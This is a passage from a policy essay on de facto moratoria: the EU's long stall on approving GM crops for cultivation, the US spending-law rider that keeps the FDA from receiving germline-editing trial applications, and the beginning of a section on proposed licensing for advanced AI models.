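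Two regulations in 2003 set the remaining rules, one on modified food and animal feed and the other on labeling and tracing. They applied from April 2004. That month national ministers failed to agree on Bt-11, a sweet maize modified to resist insects. In May the Commission approved it for sale as food, using a deadlock rule like the one in the 1990 Directive. ASIL counts two approvals in 2004, although approvals to grow modified crops in Europe remained very rare.

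### New rules or trade pressure

The new rules explain the timing of the halt's end better than trade pressure does. In 1999 the five governments had made new rules their condition for resuming approvals, and approvals resumed about a month after the EU met it. The Commission had proposed reform in February 1998, before the halt began and five years before the WTO complaint.

American pressure achieved little. By January 2002 the halt had blocked some $300 million of US corn shipments. A senior American official had named the Barcelona summit as the time for progress, but the commissioners took the subject off the agenda. American officials also opposed the labeling and tracing rules, which they expected to disrupt trade, even though these rules would remove the European governments' stated objection.

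The WTO case probably affected the Commission's actions once the rules were ready. Having the rules in place did not produce a majority for Bt-11, so approvals resumed only because the Commission was now willing to act without one, which it had been reluctant to do in 2002. By 2004 it could point to the promised safeguards, but a WTO panel was also examining its record. The EU later told the panel that the case was moot because any halt had ended, which would have been hard to argue without some approvals. Public evidence doesn't show how much each consideration mattered.

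The Commission and the biotechnology industry disagreed about whether the halt was over. In February 2006 the Commission called the claim of a moratorium "self-evidently untrue" and pointed to more than 30 approved food and feed products. EuropaBio, the industry's association, replied that the vast majority of applications were still stalled, and argued that a moratorium ends only when all applications are moving towards a decision without undue delay (Times Higher Education's *EuropaBio Q&A on the WTO trade dispute over genetically modified products*). Just Food's *EU environmental groups accuse EC of double standard on GM issue* reports seven approvals of modified foods in two years, so approvals had not stopped completely, but that number does not suggest the process was working at full capacity.

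The panel avoided choosing between these views. It told the EU to bring the general moratorium into line with WTO rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, reasoning that governments could reimpose such an informal measure. The EU said the recommendation would make no practical difference because approvals had already resumed.

The WTO adopted the report in November 2006. The two sides later agreed on a deadline for compliance, which they extended to January 2008. When the deadline passed, the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade. A month later, the United States and the EU jointly asked the arbitrator to suspend the proceedings.

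## Approvals to grow modified crops in Europe, 2004 to 2026

After 2004 the European Union regularly approved genetically modified crops for import but almost never for planting. At the end of 2025 European farmers could legally grow only one, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. The EU had approved it in 1998, before the halt began.

National governments vote on both kinds of approval but rarely reach the majority the law requires. The decision then falls to the European Commission, which has approved crops for import as food and feed but has been very reluctant to let farmers plant them.

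### What Europe imports and what it grows

On 16 December 2025 the Commission approved two kinds of maize, a soybean and an oilseed rape for food and animal feed. Castaldi (2025), in *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counts this as the fourth group of approvals that year. One approval was new and three were renewals. Each lasts ten years and covers import and processing, but not cultivation. In early 2006, more than 30 products were already approved for food and feed, compared with one crop for planting.

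Spain's livestock farmers depend heavily on imported modified crops. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that Spain buys nearly six million tons of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it modified. The EU often approves a crop for import later than the United States approves it for planting. That lag pushed Spanish traders away from their traditional North American maize suppliers, but it did not stop the trade.

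MON810 maize makes a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that protects it against corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel into the plant. Spain has registered 82 varieties of modified maize, all with this modification. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021) reproduces an earlier US report that put the area planted with MON810 at 102,000 hectares, about 1% of the EU's maize. The area fell to 48,225 hectares in 2023 and rose to 70,317 in 2024, of which 906 were in Portugal and the rest in Spain. Guerrero expected Spain alone to plant almost 70,000 hectares in 2025.

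The area is so small partly for reasons other than regulation. MON810 is worth planting only where corn borers are a serious pest. Most food manufacturers avoid modified ingredients because they would have to label them, so conventional maize sells for more. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and says that seed companies are losing interest in the market. Newer crops might attract more farmers, but food manufacturers would still have to label ingredients made from them.

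*Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, found no sign of unexpected harm to health or the environment from the 2024 crop of MON810. It also warned that one species of corn borer in north-eastern Spain may be becoming less susceptible to the crop's insecticidal protein, and that current monitoring is not sensitive enough to catch resistance early.

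### How a split vote returns the file to the Commission

EFSA assesses each crop before governments vote. If its opinion is favorable, the Commission drafts an approval and puts it to a committee of national representatives. In every vote since March 2017, a qualified majority has meant at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The committee needs a qualified majority to approve or reject a crop. Any other result counts as "no opinion", even when most countries vote against the crop, as Agence Europe explains. The Commission can then send its draft to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote again under the same rule.

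The appeal committee's vote of 27 March 2017 on planting 1507 maize shows how this works. FeedNavigator's *Vote against GM crops for cultivation in Europe* (2017) reports the result, using population shares from an association of organic farmers.

| Position | Countries | Share of countries | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 6 | 21% | 30.45% |
| Abstained | 6 | 21% | 22.28% |
| Against | 16 | 57% | 47.27% |

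The opponents had enough countries to reject the maize but fell almost 18 percentage points short on population. The supporters fell short on both. The six abstaining countries could have rejected the application by joining the opponents, which would have raised the share of the population against it to 69.55%. Joining the supporters instead would still have produced no opinion, with 12 countries and 52.73% of the population in favor.

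A government can avoid blame for either outcome by abstaining, because the Commission then has to decide. Castaldi says that after a second inconclusive vote the Commission has a "legal duty to proceed" with approval, and for imports it generally does. In June 2012, for example, a modified soybean received 149 weighted votes in favor and 87 against, with 109 abstentions. The European Commission (2012) recorded the result as no opinion and said it would go ahead with the authorization.

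Achterberg, a campaigner for the Green group in the European Parliament, describes five import authorizations that only 9 to 11 countries had backed, representing 27 to 30% of the population. Countries representing 30.45% backed maize 1507, so weak support among governments alone cannot explain why Europe kept it out of its fields. The Commission was willing to act without a majority on imports but not on planting.

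None of these sources gives the Commission's reasons. One likely reason is that the feed industry would suffer quickly if imports stopped, while few businesses depend on permission to plant any particular maize. Planting also raises environmental questions that processing imported grain mostly does not.

### Maize 1507

In 2001, during the earlier halt, the American seed company Pioneer applied for approval to grow maize 1507 in Europe. Like MON810, the crop makes its own protection against corn borers. It also tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, so farmers can spray their fields with it without killing the maize.

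EFSA's experts concluded in 2005 that the maize would not harm people, animals or the environment if farmers used it as proposed, but the Commission kept asking for further opinions. According to Alan Matthews's 2017 CAP Reform blog post, *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*, EFSA's recommendations became more nuanced over the years but its conclusion stayed the same.

Pioneer twice won court cases against the Commission for failing to follow the approval procedure. After the second ruling, in 2013, the Commission drafted an approval and put it to the governments in February 2014. They held no formal vote, but 19 countries said they opposed the maize and 5 said they supported it. The opponents had just under 60% of the voting weight, which was too little to reject the draft, so the result counted as no opinion.

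The Commission did not then approve the maize. Researchers published new papers on the environmental effects of this type of crop, and the Commission asked EFSA whether the papers changed its assessment. EFSA said in July and September 2016 that they did not. The European Parliament still urged the Commission not to approve the maize, and the governments voted twice more, in January and March 2017, without a conclusive result.

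In 2017, Pioneer's request to grow 1507 maize was back with the Commission, and György Hölvényi, a member of the European Parliament, asked how the Commission would handle it (Hölvényi (2017), in *EU authorisation for three GMO maize crops*). The Commission evidently never approved the maize, since in December 2025, 24 years after Pioneer applied, Guerrero still described MON810 as the only modified crop approved for planting in the EU. The EU had meanwhile authorized food and feed use of a maize that combines the 1507 modification with another one. Agence Europe reports that governments were later split on renewing that authorization too.

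Pioneer could meet the scientific conditions for approval. It supplied the evidence, and the EU's own scientists repeatedly accepted it. The courts could make the Commission take the next step in the procedure, but Pioneer still had no approval at the end.

Governments also voted in March 2017 on whether to renew the approval of MON810, with 8 in favor, 14 against and 6 abstaining. The vote again produced no opinion, but farmers were already growing MON810 and could continue without a decision, whereas the lack of a decision kept its competitor out. In 2026, Messéan and colleagues still cited the 1998 decision as MON810's authorization.

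The Commission approved one new crop for planting during these years, the Amflora potato, in 2010. An EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because of procedural mistakes, according to the campaign site GMWatch. The EU courts also faulted the Commission that year for stalling another crop.

### The 2015 opt-out law

In 2015 the EU tried to end the deadlock with Directive 2015/412, which allows a government to restrict or ban the planting of a modified crop on its territory even if the EU has approved it. The Commission hoped that governments would stop opposing EU-wide approvals once they could ban the crops at home.

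Nineteen of the 28 member countries used the law to exclude modified crops from all or part of their territory. Their votes on maize 1507 changed less than the Commission had hoped.

| Vote on maize 1507 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 (stated intentions) | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| January 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| March 2017 | 6 | 16 | 6 |

Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania had moved from opposition to support by January 2017, but Italy and Lithuania voted against again in March. The opt-out law achieved little, judging by a comparison of the March vote with Guerrero's list of the nine countries that did not opt out. Of the 19 countries that had opted out, 13 still voted against the maize, four abstained, and only the Netherlands and the United Kingdom voted in favor. Ireland, Portugal and Sweden, which had not opted out, also voted against it.

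The plan was politically difficult for these governments. Abstentions do not count towards a qualified majority, so many governments would have had to vote for a crop they had just banned at home. Italy did this in January 2017, as the Commission had hoped, and Bart Staes, a Green member of the European Parliament, accused it of "a remarkable lack of consistency" (Greens/EFA).

The opt-out law led to no new approvals for planting. A government opposed to modified crops could now ban them at home and still vote against approving them in Brussels.

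### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

By then breeders had gene editing, a new set of tools for changing a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from an unrelated species. The EU's law on modified organisms dates from 2001, before these tools existed, and it exempts some older ways of causing mutations.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 25 July 2018 that this exemption does not cover methods that appeared or mostly developed after the law was adopted. After the ruling, a breeder who used such a method to change a few letters of a plant's own DNA had to go through the approval process that had held up maize 1507, no matter how similar the plant was to a conventional one.

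The ruling was also hard to enforce. The EU's network of testing laboratories pointed out that no test can tell an edited plant from a naturally occurring one with identical DNA. In 2021 a Commission study concluded that the 2001 law was unfit for many edited plants. It found that the required risk assessments could be disproportionate, given how much scientists already knew about the safety of such plants.

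### The regulation on new genomic techniques

The Commission proposed separate rules for edited plants in July 2023, and negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text on 3 December 2025. This law also needed a qualified majority, and the 18 countries in favor represented about 66% of the population, one point more than necessary (Managing IP, *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*). Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026).

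Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants that breeders have edited without adding DNA from species that cannot cross with them, and divides these plants into two categories. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the agreed text, explains what belongs in each category and what the regulation leaves out.

| Plant or organism | What the developer must do |
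|---|---|
| Category 1: edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding | Show that the plant meets set criteria, after which the law treats it like a conventional plant |
| Category 2: all other edited plants that the regulation covers | Obtain approval under the existing process, with some changes |
| Plants with DNA from species that breeders could not cross with them, such as MON810 | Obtain approval under the existing process |
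| Edited animals and microorganisms | Obtain approval under the existing process |

The criteria for category 1 concern the size, type and number of changes to the DNA. A breeder may delete a stretch of any length but may insert only short new sequences, unless the inserted material comes from plants that breeders could already use. Managing IP gives the limit as fewer than 20 changes, while the agreed text says the limit should rise with the number of genome copies a plant carries.

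Under the EU's new process, a company with a category 1 plant has to show that the genetic changes fall within fixed limits, which it can largely do by examining the plant's DNA. The old process requires the company to satisfy authorities that the plant is safe, and they can always ask for another study.

At Parliament's request, the regulation excludes from category 1 any plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide, however small the edit. It excludes herbicide-tolerant plants because, according to the agreed text, careless use of them can breed resistant weeds and increase spraying. Maize 1507 has both traits, so it would remain under the old process even if somebody managed to recreate it by editing alone.

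Governments can still deadlock over crops outside category 1, because the voting rule for those crops has not changed. They can also ban the planting of category 2 crops that the EU has approved, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, criticize the lack of any new route for farm animals and microorganisms. The agreed text justifies that omission on the grounds that scientists know less about these organisms.

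The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court ruling that made the new route necessary. Until then, according to the European Commission, edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission must decide by then what information breeders must supply and how authorities will check it. It began collecting public comments on this on 31 August 2026.

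England moved faster after the United Kingdom left the EU. It passed a law on "precision bred" plants in 2023 and the detailed rules in 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes England's approach as similar to the EU's treatment of category 1.

### Research and field trials during the stall

European law allows field trials of modified crops, but few organizations run them. Guerrero describes the number of new trials as very low even in Spain, the country most open to the technology. She names three organizations that notified the authorities of trials in 2025, which are the University of Lleida for rice, the company Inari for soybeans and the Flemish research institute VIB for maize. She expects no new modified crop from Spanish research to reach the market within five years.

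Guerrero attributes this to the small chance of getting approval to sell the resulting crop. She was writing for a government that wants Europe to accept more modified crops, but her explanation is plausible. A company has to pay for field trials years before it can apply to sell a crop, and the history of maize 1507 gives it little reason to do so. The threat of activists destroying the plants is another deterrent, according to the US report that Genetic Literacy Project reproduces.

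Some research continued. Spanish laboratories have been working on citrus trees, tomatoes and tobacco plants that produce useful proteins, and Pioneer tested an edited maize in Spanish fields in 2024.

It is harder to say how much work moved abroad. The Brussels Times mentions low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize as edited crops on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. These examples suggest that Europe's rules did not prevent companies from developing such crops elsewhere. But the companies might have done this work abroad anyway, since the United States and Brazil are large markets for modified seed.

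### Democratic choice or failure to apply the law

Opponents of modified crops see the stall as democracy working, and the Commission's power to approve crops after a split vote as the real problem. The European Parliament objected to approvals 51 times between December 2015 and the vote that Achterberg describes. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019, said it was "simply not right" that the law forced the Commission to authorize imports against a clear majority of governments, and he promised to change the rules. He evidently did not end the deadlocks, since the four crops that the Commission cleared in December 2025 still went through two inconclusive votes.

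The biotechnology industry says the EU has failed to follow its own law. Beat Späth of the trade group EuropaBio told FeedNavigator that for over 15 years the EU had "systematically failed to stand by science" on modified crops. The two court rulings in Pioneer's favor support the narrower complaint that the Commission did not follow the required procedure.

In March 2017, more than half of the governments opposed maize 1507, but they represented less than half of the population and never reached the majority that the law requires for a rejection. If they wanted a different rule, they could have pressed for one openly, as they did with the opt-out law in 2015.

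That law also weakened the democratic case for the stall, because a country could now refuse a crop without deciding for its neighbors. Neighbors do have some stake, and Spain, for example, makes farmers keep modified maize at least 20 meters from the French border. But Estonia, Finland, Romania and Spain had neither opted out nor voted against maize 1507, and their farmers still could not plant it.

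## Clinical editing of the human germline, 2015 to 2026

If an American company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, the agency must treat the application as if it had never arrived. A clause in the yearly spending law has required this since December 2015. By contrast, Pioneer, which waited more than two decades for permission to grow maize 1507 in Europe, had an application on file and could ask a court to make officials process it.

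Germline editing, also called heritable genome editing, makes changes that descendants inherit, so it could in principle remove a disease such as Huntington's from a family permanently. Ordinary gene therapy alters cells in one patient, whose children normally do not inherit the change.

By 2019 more than 40 countries, including most of Europe, had banned clinical germline editing outright, according to *What Rider?*, a Biopolitical Times article from the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes the practice. A country with a ban has no approval process to stall. The United States has never passed such a ban. Its drug regulator would normally judge an embryo-editing trial much as it judges other experimental treatments, but Congress has prevented this by controlling which applications the agency may receive.

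### What nobody can yet show about an edited embryo

To edit an embryo, a laboratory fertilizes an egg and adds molecules that find a particular stretch of DNA and alter it. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell then repairs the break. The tool sometimes cuts in the wrong place. A 2020 study led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli found that CRISPR-Cas9 could also cause the loss of entire chromosomes (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*).

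An embryo can also end up as a mosaic, with an edit in only some of its cells. This happens when the editing molecules are still working after the fertilized egg has begun to divide. A clinic can test a few cells before it transfers an embryo to the womb, but testing all of them would destroy the embryo. In a hypothetical embryo where one cell in ten carries a harmful change and these cells are evenly mixed with the rest, a sample of five cells would miss the change 59% of the time.

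Other effects might appear only in adulthood or in the next generation. Ellen Wright Clayton, a physician and lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt that an edited person's children would inherit the change. It could therefore spread before anyone fully understood it.

Base editing, a newer and more precise tool, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Egli's group reported using it in early human embryos. The researchers had found that delivering the editor as messenger RNA, the usual method, harmed the embryos, so they used a ready-made protein instead. The embryos then survived much longer, and the group detected no chromosomal damage. The paper was still under peer review, and the researchers called clinical use "premature".

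### An application that legally never arrives

A trial of an unapproved drug in the United States needs an exemption from the usual rules, which a company gets by filing an investigational new drug application. The exemption takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The trial can therefore ordinarily go ahead if the FDA does nothing, whereas in Europe the Commission could block the cultivation of a crop by not acting.

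This made it risky to block embryo trials only by cutting off money for reviewing them. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the House of Representatives' bill of June 2015 would have forbidden the FDA to spend money on evaluating applications for such trials. If Congress had done only that, a company might have filed an application, waited 30 days while the FDA was unable to review it, and claimed the right to begin.

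The wording that Congress now uses closes this gap. Section 734 of the spending law for fiscal 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2026* (2025), bars the FDA from using its money to acknowledge an application for research that involves intentionally creating or modifying a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start, and the exemption "may not go into effect".

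When the FDA puts a trial on hold, it gives reasons, and the company can run another animal study or redesign the trial and try again. The agency cannot even refuse an application for an embryo trial, so a company would get neither a decision nor reasons, however good its data. Section 734 does not expressly stop the FDA from publishing general advice on the evidence such a trial would need, but the agency has little reason to write guidance for applications it is not allowed to receive.

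NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes making babies from edited embryos as illegal in the United States. That is correct in practice, because a trial without the exemption would break drug law. But the restriction applies to trials, and companies may still experiment on embryos in the laboratory with private money. (A 1996 law bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.)

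The US appropriations rider is an unusual de facto moratorium because, unlike the European halt on crops, it has a published text and expires every year unless Congress renews it. But Congress has never declared a pause on heritable editing or said what would end one.

### How the clause has lasted

In April 2015 researchers in China announced that they had edited the genomes of human embryos. The House bill followed on 17 June, and the clause became law that December. Nita Lowey, a Democrat who later chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained that it had been added without debate, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*.

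Congress came closest to dropping the clause in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. On 23 May the subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget approved a draft without it. Wagner reports in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* that Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee's chairman, had left the clause out to start a discussion of the technology, because there had been none while the clause was in force.

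On 4 June, after a short discussion, the full committee restored the clause by voice vote, adopting an amendment by Robert Aderholt, a Republican. Lowey accepted the amendment but called the clause a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case, and said other committees should settle the policy. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who had survived breast cancer and carries a mutation that raises the risk of it, supported research that might spare her grandchildren. Jeff Fortenberry, whose daughter was born with severe heart defects, warned against leaving the field to "maverick bioengineers".

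Bishop had been torn, but he came to see the clause as a safeguard until the committees that write health policy dealt with the subject. Congress was still relying on it seven years later. One likely reason is that renewing the clause only requires copying the previous year's text, while removing it would make someone answerable for any trial that followed.

On 4 June 2026, the House passed its fiscal 2027 bill with the clause in it, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The bill text published by the U.S. Congress repeats the previous year's wording. A summary from the Western Caucus, a group of House members, lists the clause among the bill's merits. Newberger and colleagues, lawyers who follow the FDA, suggest the clause may be a step towards tighter limits, though Congress had by then been renewing it for a decade.

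The 2027 bill had not become law by 30 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that the House had passed three of that year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none. Federal agencies were running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) shows that the matter was still unresolved on 3 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely outcome.

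A delay of this sort probably does not free anyone to file an application. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's funding and conditions, as the one Congress passed in November 2025 did. That law also ended a government shutdown, and Congress backdated its spending provisions, including section 734, to 1 October, so a company could not easily have argued that the clause had lapsed during the shutdown.

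Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The events of 2019 give little reason to expect them to drop the clause, since Democratic chairs removed it that year and then restored it. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that the new majority will also need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president.

### How the clause also blocks mitochondrial replacement

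The people who wanted to remove the clause in 2019 were mostly interested in a different procedure, mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that turn food into usable energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors remove the nucleus from a donor's egg and put in the nucleus from the mother's egg, either before or just after fertilization. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria mainly from the donor.

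The clause applies to this procedure even though it involves no gene editing. A daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the embryo contains a heritable change.

The FDA had been preparing to consider the technique and had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to examine the ethics of creating embryos with three genetic parents. In February 2016, less than two months after the clause became law, the institute concluded that first trials could be ethical under strict conditions. One condition was to use only male embryos, because men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. That restriction might have supported an argument that the change was not heritable, but the FDA still treats trials of the technique as barred.

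Lowey told the committee in 2019 that the United Kingdom allows mitochondrial replacement under regulation. Biopolitical Times acknowledges that the technique differs from gene editing, but defends the clause partly because removing it would have made both possible. It also cites doubts about the technique's safety and says that families at risk have other ways to avoid passing on mitochondrial diseases.

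The safety doubts are a stronger reason for the FDA to review an application closely than for forbidding it to review one at all. Congress could also have separated the two procedures with a one-sentence exemption for mitochondrial replacement, much as New Jersey reopened its reactor approvals by adding the word "storage" to a clause about waste.

John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, had already arranged for an embryo made this way to be transferred to the mother in Mexico, and she gave birth to a boy in April 2016. The pregnancy must have begun before Congress adopted the clause, so the clause cannot be why he went abroad. But the FDA already required an application for such work, and in 2017 it told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States.

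### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third child from the experiment was born later. The fathers had HIV, and He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that the virus normally uses to enter cells.

The medical case for the edits was poor. Clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child with HIV by washing his sperm before fertilization. Some people are naturally resistant to HIV because they inherited a particular shortened version of *CCR5*, but the edits made new changes to the gene in both twins instead, and one girl appeared to keep a working copy.

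A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practicing medicine illegally, and found that he had forged ethical review documents. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

He Jiankui went straight to a pregnancy, so his work showed very little about safety. Three children are too few to reveal any but the most common problems, and some effects could take decades to appear. Outside scientists cannot examine the children without exposing their families. The circular demand for evidence is hardest to meet here because the missing evidence has to come from the lives of people with edited genomes.

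Even a natural change to *CCR5* has proved hard to assess. In June 2019 a study in *Nature Medicine* used genetic data on about 400,000 British volunteers to estimate that people with two copies of the shortened version were 21% more likely to die early. Biopolitical Times was presumably referring to this study when it cited "new evidence" that week that He's edits may have harmed the twins. The researchers retracted the study in October after finding that errors in the genetic data had caused the result.

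### What a first use would have to show

After He's announcement, the American academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to define a responsible first use. The FDA has not written guidance on such use, and the commission's 2020 report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, is the closest substitute.

The commission said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without causing unwanted ones, and that nobody had yet shown they could do this. It also limited who could take part.

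| Subject | Condition for a first use |
|---|---|
| Disease | Serious, and caused by a single gene |
| Edit | Replaces the faulty version with one that is common in the population and known not to cause disease |
| Embryos | No editing of embryos that do not carry the disease |
| Parents | No other way to have a healthy, genetically related child, or only a very poor chance of one |

The condition on parents excludes nearly everyone, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose one without it. Cathy Tie, the chief executive of the startup Origin Genomics, told NPR that hundreds of millions of people have diseases such as cystic fibrosis, Huntington's and Tay-Sachs, but most couples at risk of passing on these diseases can also use embryo testing.

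If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease, and the chance that all of five embryos would have it is about one in a thousand. If one parent has a single copy of the Huntington's mutation, each embryo has an even chance of inheriting it, and all five would do so about 3% of the time. Couples often produce fewer than five usable embryos, so some end up with none free of the disease. In very rare cases every embryo will inherit the disease, for instance because one parent has two copies of the Huntington's mutation, and editing is then the only way for the couple to have a healthy, genetically related child.

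A regulator following these conditions would therefore see few volunteers, and evidence would build up slowly even if trials began.

The technical condition looks difficult but possible to meet. Unlike Sweden's demand for absolutely safe waste disposal, it concerns things that a laboratory can measure in donated embryos, and Egli's 2026 results suggest that researchers are getting closer. Checking every cell is still difficult, so a developer would probably have to show that its method hardly ever goes wrong in embryos that it takes apart, and rely on that record for an embryo it intends to transfer.

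The organizers of the Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing, held in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because it did not meet the necessary standards of safety and efficacy and because countries lacked rules for governing it responsibly.

If a company did satisfy the commission in the future, it would still have nowhere to file in the United States.

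### Calls for a fixed pause

Some scientists would prefer a declared moratorium. In 2019 Lander and his colleagues proposed one that might have begun with about five years without any clinical use. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium.

These three organizations represent scientists and companies that work on ordinary gene therapy. They know the tools well, but they also have a commercial reason to keep the public from associating their treatments with edited babies, because another scandal like He's could hurt them.

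A five-year pause starting in 2019 would have ended in 2024, when governments would have had to decide whether the evidence had changed. The American clause has already lasted longer than the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would. It comes up for renewal far more often than either moratorium would have, but the only real debate about it in eleven years seems to have been the one Bishop provoked.

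### The companies

Since 2025 several startups have been working towards clinical use anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Tie, then started Origin Genomics.

NPR visited Origin's laboratory in New York in September 2026. The company tests its gene editors on stem cells that it extracts from embryos donated by couples with a family history of genetic disease. It also tests editors on cells grown from adult skin or blood, including some with a mutation that causes breast cancer. When Tie showed the reporters an editor entering those cells, she called it "the very first step".

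No application can currently succeed in the United States, so the founders must expect the law to change or hope to work elsewhere. Tie says she wants to persuade people to reconsider.

Some of the companies' natural allies make their case harder to win. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, partly to bring investors and embryo-editing companies together. Undark reported clear interest there in making children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The 2020 commission would have ruled out such enhancement for a first use, and many opponents fear it most. Clayton also objects that gene treatments costing millions of dollars per patient would reach only the wealthy and widen differences in health.

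The clause has probably prevented very few embryo-editing trials so far. Nobody appears to have had data that would have satisfied the FDA, and the available evidence would have given the agency good reason to put any trial on hold. The clause has more plausibly delayed mitochondrial replacement, for which the Institute of Medicine had set out acceptable conditions by early 2016. It will matter more for gene editing once one of these companies believes its evidence is good enough to submit.

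## What an AI licence would ask applicants to prove, 2023 to 2026

An American company needs no federal permission to release a more capable AI model, whereas starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires permission that the regulator cannot grant. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and at the start of December members were still rewriting one of the main bills. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a process for developers to share new models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

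The government can stop a model by other means. In June it forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. But a developer may go ahead unless somebody intervenes, whereas an approval process would make it wait.

Some proposals would reverse that default. Whether they would cause a de facto moratorium depends largely on what a developer would have to prove, which nobody has yet specified in any detail.

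### From Altman's request to the Sanders–Casar bill

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, OpenAI intended it to cover only the most powerful models. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay from that period, explains that a licence would be required for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The essay objects that training keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold would be effective for a few years at most.

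In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a formal approval process for new models. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) traces the idea partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Anthropic had withheld it from the public in April and given a few companies access to improve their defenses. Some officials wanted independent tests under government supervision before any such model reached consumers, much as the FDA requires for drugs. The order Trump signed in June didn't go that far.

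Lyons argues that the comparison with drugs fails because a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, while a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs. He doubts that officials could certify a model as safe, because even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate ordinary factual errors.

Lyons has a point about measurement, because AI regulators would lack the agreed tests that drug regulators have. The factual errors are weaker evidence for his argument, because a licence could allow a model to make mistakes as long as it was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He would rather rely on companies' own testing and on lawsuits after harm occurs, but lawsuits are little use against harm too large for anyone to compensate.

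Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal on 23 September 2026. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A company would then need authorization to develop an advanced model and approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The two steps resemble the construction permit and operating licence for American nuclear reactors.

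The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across many kinds of task, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research.

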